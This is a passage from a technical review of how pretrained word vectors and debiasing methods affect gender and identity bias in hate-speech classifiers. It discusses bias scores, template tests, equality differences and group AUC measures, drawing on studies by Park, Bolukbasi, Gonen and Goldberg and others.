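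Antoniak and Mimno report that earlier work showed that WEAT needs paired words of similar frequency, and that a researcher can choose word lists to produce a desired result. They recommend that researchers explain their lists and compare them with alternatives.

Katô and Miyao take the lists from the labelled data instead. They rank words by how much more likely each is to appear in hateful tweets than in tweets overall, leave out words found in fewer than ten tweets, and choose by hand from the top 40. They find words typical of each group in a similar way. The score then measures the associations that a classifier for that kind of text would encounter, although hand selection leaves room for judgement.

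### Comparison with surveys of online hate

Elsafoury and colleagues tried to validate the SOS score by comparing it with a survey of people aged 15 to 30 in four countries. Among the 1,033 participants in the United States, 61 per cent of LGBTQ people, 60 per cent of ethnic minorities and 44 per cent of women had experienced online hate. For each vector set, they correlated these percentages with the three groups' SOS scores, and they concluded that the score reflects the hate people experience online.

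Three groups are too few to support that conclusion. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Two of the percentages are also nearly equal, so the correlation mostly reflects whether women score lower or higher than the other two groups. They score lower in word2vec, where the published figures give a correlation of 0.999, and higher in Twitter GloVe, where the correlation is almost exactly −1.

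Elsafoury and colleagues also count the negative correlations as support, because they expected them in the sets most biased against women. But the SOS score itself determines which sets those are, so this part of the validation is circular. The match with word2vec could be real, but the data aren't enough to distinguish it from chance.

A second survey gave the opposite pattern. Elsafoury's *Darkness can not drive out darkness*, an earlier study of five vector sets, also used a poll of 1,000 American adults about online harassment. The Twitter, Urban Dictionary and 4chan vectors matched this poll well, while word2vec and the Wikipedia GloVe vectors did not. Elsafoury suggests that social media vectors reflect everyday abuse, while vectors from news and Wikipedia reflect extremism. This is possible, but each survey covers only three groups, so almost any set of scores will match one survey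 or another.

### Bias scores and F1

Elsafoury and colleagues also tested whether the bias scores of word vectors explain how well a classifier detects hate speech. For example, they expected vectors that link women strongly with swearing to do best on sexist tweets. They correlated five bias measures, including WEAT, RNSB and SOS, with the F1 scores of two classifiers on four datasets. This gave 40 correlations, each computed across the 15 vector sets.

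Only the correlation between RNSB and the BiLSTM's F1 on HateEval, 0.540, was significant at the 0.05 level. If the bias scores were unrelated to F1, about two of 40 such tests would still be expected to reach significance by chance. The correlations for SOS ranged from 0.100 to 0.396. When used with the BiLSTM, Twitter GloVe and GloVe 840B tied for the best F1 on sexist tweets, although their SOS scores for women were 0.679 and 0.318.

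The test could have missed a moderate relationship, since a correlation across 15 sets has to reach about 0.51 to be significant. All eight SOS correlations were positive, but this is weak evidence of a relationship because they share the same 15 vector sets. Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. The earlier five-set study found a correlation of 0.974 between SOS and the BiLSTM's F1 on HateEval, but with 15 sets it was only 0.100.

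Neither result shows whether the classifiers treat groups fairly, because F1 doesn't depend on which groups the errors affect. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, F1 would be the same if all 40 false positives were comments about gay people.

A biased association could raise F1, since treating "woman" as a sign of abuse helps on a test set with the same skew as the training data. A positive correlation could therefore have meant that the vectors contained useful information about abuse or that they made an unfair shortcut more likely. Testing whether bias scores predict differences in errors between groups would instead require error rates for each group.

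### Newer vectors and contextual models

Altinok (2024), in *Gender Bias in Turkish Word Embeddings*, trained compact subword vectors on 20 billion words of Turkish web text and compared each word with the vectors for "woman" and "man". About 87 per cent of the vocabulary scored as masculine. So did all but 11 of 973 pronouns, including forms of "this" and "who", which makes it doubtful that a score of zero was neutral. The web text had also been filtered for obscene content, so the vectors would be a poor guide to links between women and profanity.

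Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, adapted the idea to three contextual models, including BERT. The new score uses 1,638 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as one that calls an Arab person "vile" and one that says "nice". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the rest of the sentence a higher probability with the offensive word. In BERT, the share was 0.580 for non-white ethnic groups and 0.501 for white ones. It was slightly lower for women than for men (0.476 against 0.510), and lower for LGBTQ people than for straight people (0.576 against 0.714), although the figure for straight people comes from only 42 pairs. These scores don't show a consistent disadvantage for marginalised groups, and they aren't comparable with those for static vectors.

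The GloVe vectors that Stanford released in 2025 would be an obvious next set to measure, since Carlson and colleagues did not test them for group associations. Reddit supplied nearly a third of the text for the larger set, so the results for static vectors from social media may be relevant to it. The smaller set is less up to date than its name suggests, because about 74 per cent of its text is newswire from 1994 to 2010, which the researchers included twice to balance the growth of Wikipedia. Its associations for older terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" may therefore still depend heavily on news from that period, while those for newer terms such as "nonbinary" probably come mostly from Wikipedia.

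## Treatment of identity terms when the vectors are changed

If pretrained vectors contribute to a classifier's errors on identity terms, swapping one set for another should change those errors even when the labelled comments stay the same. F1 and overall AUC can't show this, so researchers measure classifier bias, the difference in errors between groups, on either template sentences or real posts.

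### Templates and equality differences

Dixon and colleagues devised the template test that Park and colleagues later adapted. They put about 50 identity terms into the same patterns, such as the harmless "I am (identity term)" and the toxic "I hate all (identity term)". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, any difference in how the classifier treats two terms must come from the terms themselves.

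To summarise the differences, they compare the false positive rate for each term $t$ with the rate for the whole test set:

$$\text{FPED}=\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right|$$

False positive equality difference (FPED) adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate. FNED does the same for false negative rates. If the overall false positive rate is 0.20, the rate for women is 0.30 and the rate for men is 0.10, FPED is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. With two groups of equal size, as in this example, FPED equals the gap between their rates, but it doesn't show which group has the higher rate.

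The sum grows with the number of terms, so values from studies with different word lists aren't comparable. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their original Wikipedia classifier, but one model tested on 50 terms can't score above 50, because each term adds at most 1. They trained each model ten times, so the figure is probably a total over the ten runs, or about 0.15 per term in each run. After they added harmless passages to the training data, the FPED fell to 52.94, or about 0.11 per term in each run.

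Equality differences also depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the classifier's false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal. An operator who wants fewer false positives would set a higher threshold, which could widen or narrow the gap between groups.

### AUC by group

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing a threshold by computing AUC on selected parts of the test data. In the names of its measures, "positive" means toxic, "subgroup" means comments that mention a given identity group, and "background" means all other comments.

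| Measure | Harmless comments used | Toxic comments used | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | confusion between toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | mention the group | don't mention it | false positives on the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | don't mention the group | mention it | missed toxic comments that mention the group |

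Suppose two harmless comments about gay people score 0.3 and 0.6, and two toxic comments about something else score 0.5 and 0.9. The classifier puts only one of the four harmless-toxic pairs in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.5), so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

Subgroup AUC alone can miss the main problem, which is a shift in the scores of all comments that mention a group. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave higher scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic or not. The AUC was 0.93 within each of three groups of comments but only 0.79 when they pooled the groups, because harmless comments about short people scored higher than toxic comments about others. BPSN AUC is designed to detect this kind of shift.

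### Random, FastText and word2vec vectors on sexist tweets

Park and colleagues ran the most direct test of how vectors affect identity terms. They trained three networks on the tweets labelled for sexism, starting from random vectors, FastText vectors learned from Wikipedia or Google's word2vec vectors. They measured AUC on held-out tweets and on the 576 pairs of template sentences, which combine gender words with general terms such as "filthy" and "neat". Each figure is the average of ten runs.

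| Network | Vectors | AUC, tweets | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.261 | 0.249 |
| CNN | FastText | 0.906 | 0.620 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| CNN | word2vec | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| GRU | random | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.132 | 0.136 |
| GRU | FastText | 0.887 | 0.661 | 0.312 | 0.284 |
| GRU | word2vec | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| GRU with attention | random | 0.868 | 0.586 | 0.236 | 0.219 |
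| GRU with attention | FastText | 0.891 | 0.639 | 0.324 | 0.365 |
| GRU with attention | word2vec | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |

Pretrained vectors made every network more accurate but also widened every gap between its results on sentences about women and those about men. With the CNN, replacing random vectors with FastText raised AUC on the tweets from 0.881 to 0.906 and FPED from 0.249 to 0.327. The test has equal numbers of sentences about women and men, so an FPED of 0.327 means that the two false positive rates were about 33 percentage points apart. In every experiment, the classifier was more likely to flag the sentences about women.

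FNED and FPED are within 0.05 of each other in every row. One would expect this if a word for a woman raises the score of hostile and harmless sentences alike. The classifier would then flag more harmless sentences about women and miss more hostile ones about men.

The smaller gaps with random vectors may partly reflect classifiers that could barely do the task. The GRU with random vectors had the smallest gap, but its AUC on the templates was only 0.536, close to guessing. A low AUC doesn't guarantee a small gap, though, because a classifier that flagged every sentence about women and none about men would have an AUC of 0.5 and an FPED of 1.

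FastText and word2vec make a better comparison, because they gave almost identical AUCs on the tweets and similar ones on the templates. FPED was higher with FastText in all three networks, by 0.064, 0.030 and 0.059. The labels and networks were the same, so the difference came from either the vectors or chance. Park and colleagues don't report how much the ten runs varied, so chance is hard to rule out for any one network, but the consistent direction makes it a less likely explanation for all three.

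The results also qualify their suggestion that max-pooling and attention increase bias. The CNN's FPED was 0.113 higher than the plain GRU's with random vectors, but only 0.009 higher with word2vec.

### The same test with different training data

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60,000 tweets from the Founta collection, 18.5 per cent of them abusive or hateful.

| Network | Vectors | AUC, tweets | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
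|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random | 0.926 | 0.893 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| CNN | FastText | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| CNN | word2vec | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| GRU | random | 0.919 | 0.850 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| GRU | FastText | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| GRU | word2vec | 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| GRU with attention | random | 0.927 | 0.914 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| GRU with attention | FastText | 0.956 | 0.998 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
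| GRU with attention | word2vec | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

Pretraining again raised AUC, but every equality difference was below 0.05. Word2vec now had a higher FPED than FastText in all three networks, by about 0.02. In two of the three, both pretrained sets had a lower FPED than random vectors. Which pretrained set gives the larger gap therefore depends on the labelled data.

Changing the training data affected FPED much more than changing the vectors did. With FastText, the CNN's FPED fell from 0.327 to 0.001 when the training data changed, while changing the vectors on the sexist tweets never moved it by more than 0.15. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new dataset's larger size, class balance and collection method. These are all features of the labelled data, which fits the label route.

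However, the templates exaggerate this contrast. They use general insults, which suit a classifier trained on abuse of all kinds but not one trained only on sexism. "You are a disgusting man" is hostile, but few people would label it sexist. The Founta classifiers with pretrained vectors got nearly every template right, so any gap between the groups had to be small. With two groups of equal size, FPED can't exceed twice the overall false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless sentences therefore can't have an FPED above 0.04, even if every sentence it wrongly flags is about women.

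### Six ways of representing a tweet

Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, compared two word-count inputs (plain counts, or TF, and TF-IDF), two sets of static vectors (Twitter GloVe and FastText vectors from Wikipedia and news) and two contextual models (BERT and RoBERTa). They combined each with six standard classifiers and trained on three collections: HatEval (the tweets that Elsafoury and colleagues call HateEval), the racist and sexist tweets that Badjatiya and colleagues used, and the Davidson tweets.

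Nascimento and colleagues' test set has 10,728 sentences, 7,776 of them hateful, made by putting 24 gender terms into fixed patterns. Most of the patterns come from HateCheck, a set of test cases designed to be hard for classifiers. They average the gaps over the terms instead of adding them up. If the false positive rate were 0.30 for each of the 12 words for women and 0.10 for each of the 12 words for men, their FPED would be 0.10, while Park and colleagues' formula would give 0.20.

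The next table shows the mean of this FPED over five of the classifiers. It leaves out XGBoost, a system of boosted decision trees, for a reason given below.

| Input | HatEval | Racist and sexist tweets | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.164 |
| TF-IDF | 0.147 | 0.186 | 0.147 |
| GloVe | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| FastText | 0.099 | 0.148 | 0.090 |
| BERT | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.082 |
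| RoBERTa | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.106 |

Word counts (TF) contain no pretrained information, yet their gaps are about as large as those of GloVe and FastText, or larger. On the racist and sexist tweets, the three gaps are within 0.001 of one another. Labels alone can therefore produce gaps of this size. GloVe and FastText differ clearly only on the Davidson tweets, where FastText has the smaller gap. The pattern for FNED is much the same.

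The classifiers behind these averages differ widely. On the racist and sexist tweets, logistic regression had an FPED of 0.092 with TF and 0.251 with GloVe, but a decision tree had 0.212 with TF and 0.078 with GloVe. A likely reason is that a tree built on word counts can split on whether "woman" is present, whereas no single number in a GloVe vector stands for that word. Nascimento and colleagues conclude that word counts are more biased than the other inputs, but for logistic regression and support vector machines on these tweets, GloVe was more biased than either kind of word count.

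BERT and RoBERTa usually had the smallest gaps, but none of the classifiers did much better than chance on the template task. Subgroup AUC, averaged over the 24 terms, ranged from 0.480 to 0.572 across all inputs, classifiers and collections. One neural network with GloVe had an AUC of 0.871 on real tweets and 0.480 on the templates. Nascimento and colleagues treat subgroup AUC as a measure of bias, but an average over all terms cannot show differences between them, and here it mainly reflects the classifiers' poor overall performance.

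XGBoost with TF, trained on the racist and sexist tweets, reached an AUC of 0.832 on real tweets. On the templates, its FPED and FNED were exactly zero and its subgroup AUC was 0.500. It looks perfectly fair, but most likely only because it gave every template sentence the same label. A milder form of this problem could explain the small gaps for BERT and RoBERTa, if changing one word barely changes the vector for the whole sentence.

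Two other choices limit what the study shows about word vectors. Nascimento and colleagues reduced words to their stems before looking them up, which turned "female" into "femal". A pretrained set may have no entry for such a stem, or only a poor one learned from typing errors. They also averaged over 24 separate terms, which mixes the gap between women and men with differences among words for the same gender, such as "girl" and "grandmother".

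### The 2019 Jigsaw challenge

In 2019 Jigsaw ran a second Kaggle competition, the Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification challenge, which scored entries on real comments and took identity groups into account. The data were almost 2 million posts from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that had closed. Paid raters had labelled several hundred thousand of these posts with the identity groups mentioned in them.

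Morzhov, in *Avoiding Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification with Neural Networks*, sets out the score:

$$\text{score}=\frac14\,\text{AUC}_{\text{overall}}+\frac14\sum_{a=1}^{3}\left(\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}m_{s,a}^{-5}\right)^{-1/5}$$

Here $m_{s,a}$ is the value for group $s$ of one of Borkan and colleagues' three AUC measures, and $N$ is the number of groups. The power of −5 pulls the average towards the group with the lowest score. Two groups with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.75 have an ordinary mean of 0.85, but this formula gives 0.82.

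Only Weights & Biases' *Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, an unfinished draft that doesn't describe its model, directly tests how swapping vectors changes this score. The score was 0.90 without pretrained vectors, 0.9230 with GloVe, 0.9228 with FastText and 0.9234 with both. An anonymous entrant's notes, HackMD's *Toxicity Classification*, rate FastText slightly better than GloVe. Neither source is strong, but both suggest that the choice between GloVe and FastText hardly mattered.

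The gain from pretraining, about 0.02, is compatible with what Park and colleagues found, though the two results may seem opposed. All four parts of the challenge score tend to rise when a classifier gets better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, so a classifier could improve its score while the gap between groups stayed the same or grew. The draft gives only the combined score, which isn't enough to tell whether the gap shrank, stayed the same or grew.

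Contextual models did somewhat better. Morzhov's two recurrent networks, which used GloVe and FastText, scored 0.939 and 0.940, while BERT scored 0.944 and an ensemble of all of them scored 0.946. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* lists similar figures for other entries, with 0.943 for a single small BERT and 0.947 for a combination of contextual models. More than 3,000 teams took part. Vasserman's Jigsaw slide deck, *Conversation—AI*, reports that the winners used BERT models and weighted the training data according to the identities mentioned. This weighting does not change the word vectors.

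A model can score high on this measure and still show a visible bias. One of Morzhov's recurrent networks gave "I am a white man" a toxicity score of 0.01 and "I am a gay white man" 0.30. Adding the word "gay" raised the score thirtyfold, although a threshold of 0.5 would classify both sentences as non-toxic.

Reichert and colleagues used the same comments and reported error rates directly. Their LSTM with GloVe vectors wrongly flagged 4 per cent of comments that mention an identity and 2 per cent of the others. A two-layer network on TF-IDF features wrongly flagged 3 and 1 per cent. After they balanced the training data, the rates were 24 and 20 per cent for the LSTM, and 10 and 6 per cent for a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. The gap between the two groups of comments was therefore the same with and without pretrained vectors, at 2 percentage points before balancing and 4 after.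 However, the type of classifier changed along with the input, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the vectors.

The reported false negative rates, 0.08 for comments that mention an identity and 0.03 for the others, are too low for the LSTM's AUC of 0.75. A classifier with so few errors would have an AUC of at least 0.88. The rates seem to be shares of all comments in each group, not just the toxic ones. Dividing them by the share of comments that are toxic (14.9 and 6.8 per cent) suggests that the LSTM missed about 54 per cent of toxic comments that mention an identity and 44 per cent of other toxic comments.

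### Two sets of vectors from the same tweets

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the source text constant by training word2vec and FastText on the same 3.6 million English tweets. They froze each set of vectors in a CNN, trained the CNN on the Founta collection and tested it on 10,000 real tweets, which they had labelled by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither. Their main experiment examined correlations with vector bias scores, but they also report results for the unaltered vectors.

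Changing only the embedding algorithm reversed the gap in precision between hate aimed at men and hate aimed at women. With FastText, precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate aimed at men, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower. With both, recall was 6 points lower for hate aimed at men, meaning the classifier missed a larger share of it.

The study measures precision, although its appendix gives the formula for equal false positive rates. Unlike a false positive rate, precision depends on how many of a group's tweets are hateful. A difference in that number could explain a constant gap between men and women, but not one that changes sign on the same test tweets. Noise is a more serious worry. The study gives no margin of error for these baseline gaps, and they would be unreliable if few of the 10,000 tweets were hateful and aimed at men. The vectors were also trained on only 38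 million words, about one seven-hundredth of the text used for Stanford's Twitter GloVe, so public vectors may behave differently.

This is still the best evidence from real posts that the vectors affect how a classifier treats groups. It also casts doubt on the nearly perfect template results for the Founta collection. Park and colleagues' classifiers, trained on those tweets, had equality differences below 0.05 on the templates, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found gaps of 4 to 10 points on real tweets from the same collection. The classifiers and measures differ, but the templates could well have been too easy to reveal errors that appear in real posts.

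### The same classifiers on templates and real posts

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier from Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service, on both kinds of data. The later version was trained with the extra harmless text that Dixon and colleagues had proposed. On the templates, the BPSN AUC improved from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". A score of 0.43 is worse than guessing, since it means that harmless sentences containing "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not.

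Both versions showed more bias on real comments than on the templates. The groups that did worst on the templates were also among the worst on real comments, so the templates had identified the right problem. But the improvement was mainly in comments of under 100 characters. The two versions differed much less over all comments, so the templates alone would have made the remedy look far more successful than it was.

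Templates are best for showing whether an identity term causes a difference in score. When two sentences differ only in using "gay" or "straight", a difference in score can't come from the topic, tone or length, as it can with real posts. In the Civil Comments data, 28 per cent of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8 per cent of all comments. Harmless comments on heated subjects may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the identity term, and raters may label them less consistently.

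Template results can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter an error, because nobody knows how often people write sentences like the templates. Real posts are better for this, and they also include mentions that a list of terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage" or an indirect description of atheists, both of which the Civil Comments raters could tag.

The effect of changing word vectors may depend most on sentence length. Park and colleagues' templates are only a few words long, so the vector for "woman" makes up a large part of the classifier's input. Civil Comments posts average 54 words, so the same vector makes up a much smaller part. The difference of 0.03 to 0.06 in FPED between FastText and word2vec on sexist tweets is therefore probably larger than the same swap would cause in comments of ordinary length, though it may be close to the effect in short replies.

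## Removing bias from the vectors and retraining the classifier

Debiasing alters word vectors to remove or weaken a group association. A researcher can then retrain the same classifier on the same labelled comments and check whether its errors change. In principle, this tests whether bias enters through the vectors more cleanly than replacing GloVe with FastText does, because the corpus and vocabulary stay the same. But the results conflict. On sexist tweets, debiased vectors widened the gap between women and men in one study and narrowed it in another, while balancing the labelled data narrowed it in both.

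### Hard debiasing

The standard method comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, who applied it to Google's word2vec vectors. After scaling every vector to length 1, they take three steps:

1. Find a gender direction. They subtract the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and take the direction that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences. A single pair would be unreliable, since "man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation.
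2. Neutralise every word that isn't gendered by definition, by subtracting its component along the gender direction.
3. Equalise pairs such as "woman" and "man", so that the two words differ only along the gender direction and by equal amounts on either side of zero.

With $g$ for the gender direction, also of length 1, neutralising replaces a word's vector $w$ with

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

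Equalising averages the two vectors of a pair and removes the gender component of the average, which leaves a shared vector $\nu$. The pair's new vectors are

$$w'=\nu\pm\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

In an invented example with two numbers per word, the first number is the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After hard debiasing | Similarity to "stupid" before | Similarity to "stupid" after |
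|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | | |
| woman | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.71, 0.70) | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| man | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.71, 0.70) | 0.28 | 0.70 |

"Stupid" loses its first number and returns to length 1. The average of "woman" and "man" is (0.1, 0.7), so $\nu$ is (0, 0.7), and each word gets 0.71 on its own side. The insult is now equally similar to both words. (In two dimensions, neutralising leaves almost nothing to tell words apart, but real vectors have 299 other dimensions.)

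The method equalises associations but doesn't necessarily weaken them. In the example, "man" moves much closer to the insult. If every word for a group of people resembled insults, equalising the associations would leave a classifier just as likely to flag all those words.

In the simple one-word classifier described earlier, a training step on one word changes another word's score according to the dot product of their vectors. After hard debiasing, every neutral word has the same dot product with "woman" as with "man", so training on "stupid" changes both scores by exactly the same amount. This removes that part of the vector route. The label route remains, because "woman" and "man" still have opposite gender components. If treating female words as a sign of abuse helps the classifier fit the labelled comments, it can still put weight on that component.

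The result also depends on which words count as gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, which brought the list to 6,449 out of 3 million words. The classifier had an F1 of only 0.63 in cross-validation, so it probably misclassified some words. This could matter for gendered slurs, which keep their gender component only if they are on the list.

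The method did what it was designed to do. Crowd workers judged 19 per cent of the top 150 "she is to he" analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6 per cent afterwards. Scores on standard tests of vector quality barely changed. None of these tests involved an abuse classifier.

### Soft debiasing and groups other than women and men

Equalising can destroy useful distinctions. "Grandfather", for instance, has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. Soft debiasing therefore shrinks the gender component instead of deleting it. It looks for a matrix $T$, which it applies to every vector, that minimises

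$$\lVert (TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert (TN)^{\top}(TB)\rVert_F^2$$

Here $W$ contains all the vectors, $N$ those of the neutral words, and $B$ the gender direction. The first term penalises changes in the dot products between words, and the second penalises any gender component left in neutral words. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of that component, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.2. Suppose $T$ halves the first number of each vector in the invented example. After rescaling, "stupid" has a similarity of 0.97 to "woman" and 0.75 to "man", so the difference shrinks from 0.68 to 0.22.

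*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended hard and soft debiasing to race and religion. Its versions replace word pairs with larger sets, one word per group, and measure how each word differs from its set's average. The paper also introduced a vector bias score called mean average cosine similarity (MAC). Despite its name, MAC averages the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) between identity terms and words that should be unrelated to them. A score of 1 means no association on average. On word2vec vectors from American Reddit posts, hard debiasing raised MAC for race from 0.892 to 0.925, and soft debiasing raised it to 0.985. For religion, hard debiasing did better, raising MAC from 0.859 to 0.934, while soft debiasing raised it to 0.894.

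MAC averages over the groups, so its score doesn't reflect differences between them. This is a weakness for measuring fairness. Two groups at distances of 0.6 and 1.0 get the same score as two groups both at 0.8.

### What neighbouring words still reveal

The best-known objection to these methods is that they remove one direction and leave the rest of the vectors' arrangement almost intact. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested hard-debiased word2vec vectors on the 500 most female and 500 most male words before debiasing, excluding words gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels sorted the 1,000 words into two groups, which matched the words' original gender associations 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original vectors. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it was still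 close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Words with the same gender association still cluster together after debiasing, and a classifier can use these clusters to recover the association. Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 gender-associated words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original association correctly 88.9 per cent of the time on the debiased vectors, compared with 98.3 per cent on the original vectors and 50 per cent for guessing. Manzini and colleagues found that clusters also remain after debiasing for race and religion.

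The words most strongly associated with women in the experiment included "mums", "breastfeeding" and "petite". If abuse in the training data often contains words like these, a toxicity classifier could learn to raise the scores of the whole cluster, and then flag a harmless comment about breastfeeding that never uses the word "woman". Template test sets wouldn't catch this error, since they vary only the identity term. Gonen and Goldberg's experiments didn't test whether toxicity classifiers behave this way.

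Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, debiased word2vec, GloVe and Numberbatch for combinations of gender and race, but they also tested only the quality of the vectors. Their method removes directions for warmth ("genuine" against "fake") and competence ("able" against "unable"). They ranked the combined identities by similarity to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing, and the two rankings correlated above 0.997 for every set. They took this as a sign that the vectors kept their meaning, but it could equally mean that the groups closest to "unfriendly" before debiasing were still the closest afterwards.

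### How hard debiasing can widen a gap

Removing gender from neutral words can make gender easier for a classifier to detect. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found this in a different task, predicting a person's occupation from an online biography. They applied a bidirectional GRU with attention and frozen GloVe vectors to about 397,000 biographies covering 28 occupations. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier correctly identified, then averaged the gaps.

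| Vectors | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| Hard-debiased | 0.807 | 0.119 |
| Every word neutralised, pairs equalised | 0.817 | 0.069 |
| Original GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 |

Hard debiasing made the gap about 30 per cent wider. Prost and colleagues explain this using the average gender component of the words in each biography. About 95 per cent of the words are neutral, and with the original vectors their small, haphazard gender components obscure the signal from words such as "she". Hard debiasing sets those components to zero, which leaves only the signal from the gendered words. A second classifier supports this explanation, as it correctly guessed a person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography 86 per cent of the time with the original vectors and 88 per cent after hard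 debiasing.

Neutralising every word, including "she" and "he", reduced that figure to 66 per cent and narrowed the occupation gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Combining this with equalising gives both words in a pair the same vector. A toxicity classifier with these vectors frozen would have to give "You are a good woman" and "You are a good man" the same score, so its template gap for such pairs would be zero by construction. It also couldn't tell a remark about women from the same remark about men, which is a drawback if the task is to detect sexism.

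### Debiased vectors and swapped genders on sexist tweets

After comparing vector sets, Park and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps. They used the debiased word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published, and made two changes to the training data. The first, gender swapping, adds copies of the training tweets with male and female words swapped, so that neither gender predicts the label. The second trains the whole classifier on the Founta tweets, which showed much less gender bias, before training it on the sexist tweets.

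| Change | FPED, CNN | FPED, GRU | FPED, GRU with attention | AUC on tweets, GRU | AUC on templates, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original word2vec) | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.306 | 0.887 | 0.633 |
| Debiased vectors | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.330 | 0.882 | 0.658 |
| Gender swapping | 0.104 | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.879 | 0.657 |
| Debiased vectors and swapping | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| Founta tweets first | 0.240 | 0.181 | 0.212 | 0.874 | 0.761 |
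| Founta tweets first and swapping | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.768 |
| All three | 0.095 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Debiased vectors alone raised FPED in all three networks, most of all in the CNN, from 0.263 to 0.337. The gap in false negatives rose in the CNN but fell slightly in the other two. Gender swapping alone cut the GRU's FPED from 0.254 to 0.040, and adding debiased vectors cut it further to 0.027. Together, the two methods lowered AUC on the tweets from 0.887 to 0.873.

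Neither the vector route nor the label route alone predicts an increase, but an increase does fit Prost and colleagues' explanation. Female words help the classifier predict the labels, and hard debiasing makes those words easier to detect. Swapping balances the labels, so female words no longer help. Debiasing then narrowed the gap in every network, by 0.008, 0.013 and 0.039, which suggests that the vectors contribute a small gap of their own. The two smaller improvements could be noise, though, and Park and colleagues don't say whether training adjusted the debiased vectors, which could have restored part of the association.

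Their main figures, reductions of 98 per cent in FNED and 89 per cent in FPED, come from the GRU with both debiased vectors and swapping, and swapping accounted for most of the reductions. That classifier performed poorly on the template task, with an AUC of 0.667. The attention network with all three changes looks like a better result, with an FPED of 0.030 and a template AUC of 0.912, though its AUC on the tweets fell from 0.890 to 0.855.

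### A second test that disagrees

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, ran a similar experiment and got a different result. They used an LSTM and only 12,097 tweets from the same collection, because many of the original tweets were no longer available. Besides swapping, they tried reweighting, which makes a training tweet count for more if its label is unusual for tweets containing the same gender words. If 60 per cent of the tweets containing a given word were sexist, against 25 per cent overall, each sexist tweet with that word would get a weight of 0.42 and each harmless one 1.88.

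| Training data | Vectors | AUC on tweets | AUC on templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GloVe | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Original | debiased | 0.900 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Swapped | GloVe | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Swapped | debiased | 0.890 | 0.611 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Reweighted | GloVe | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
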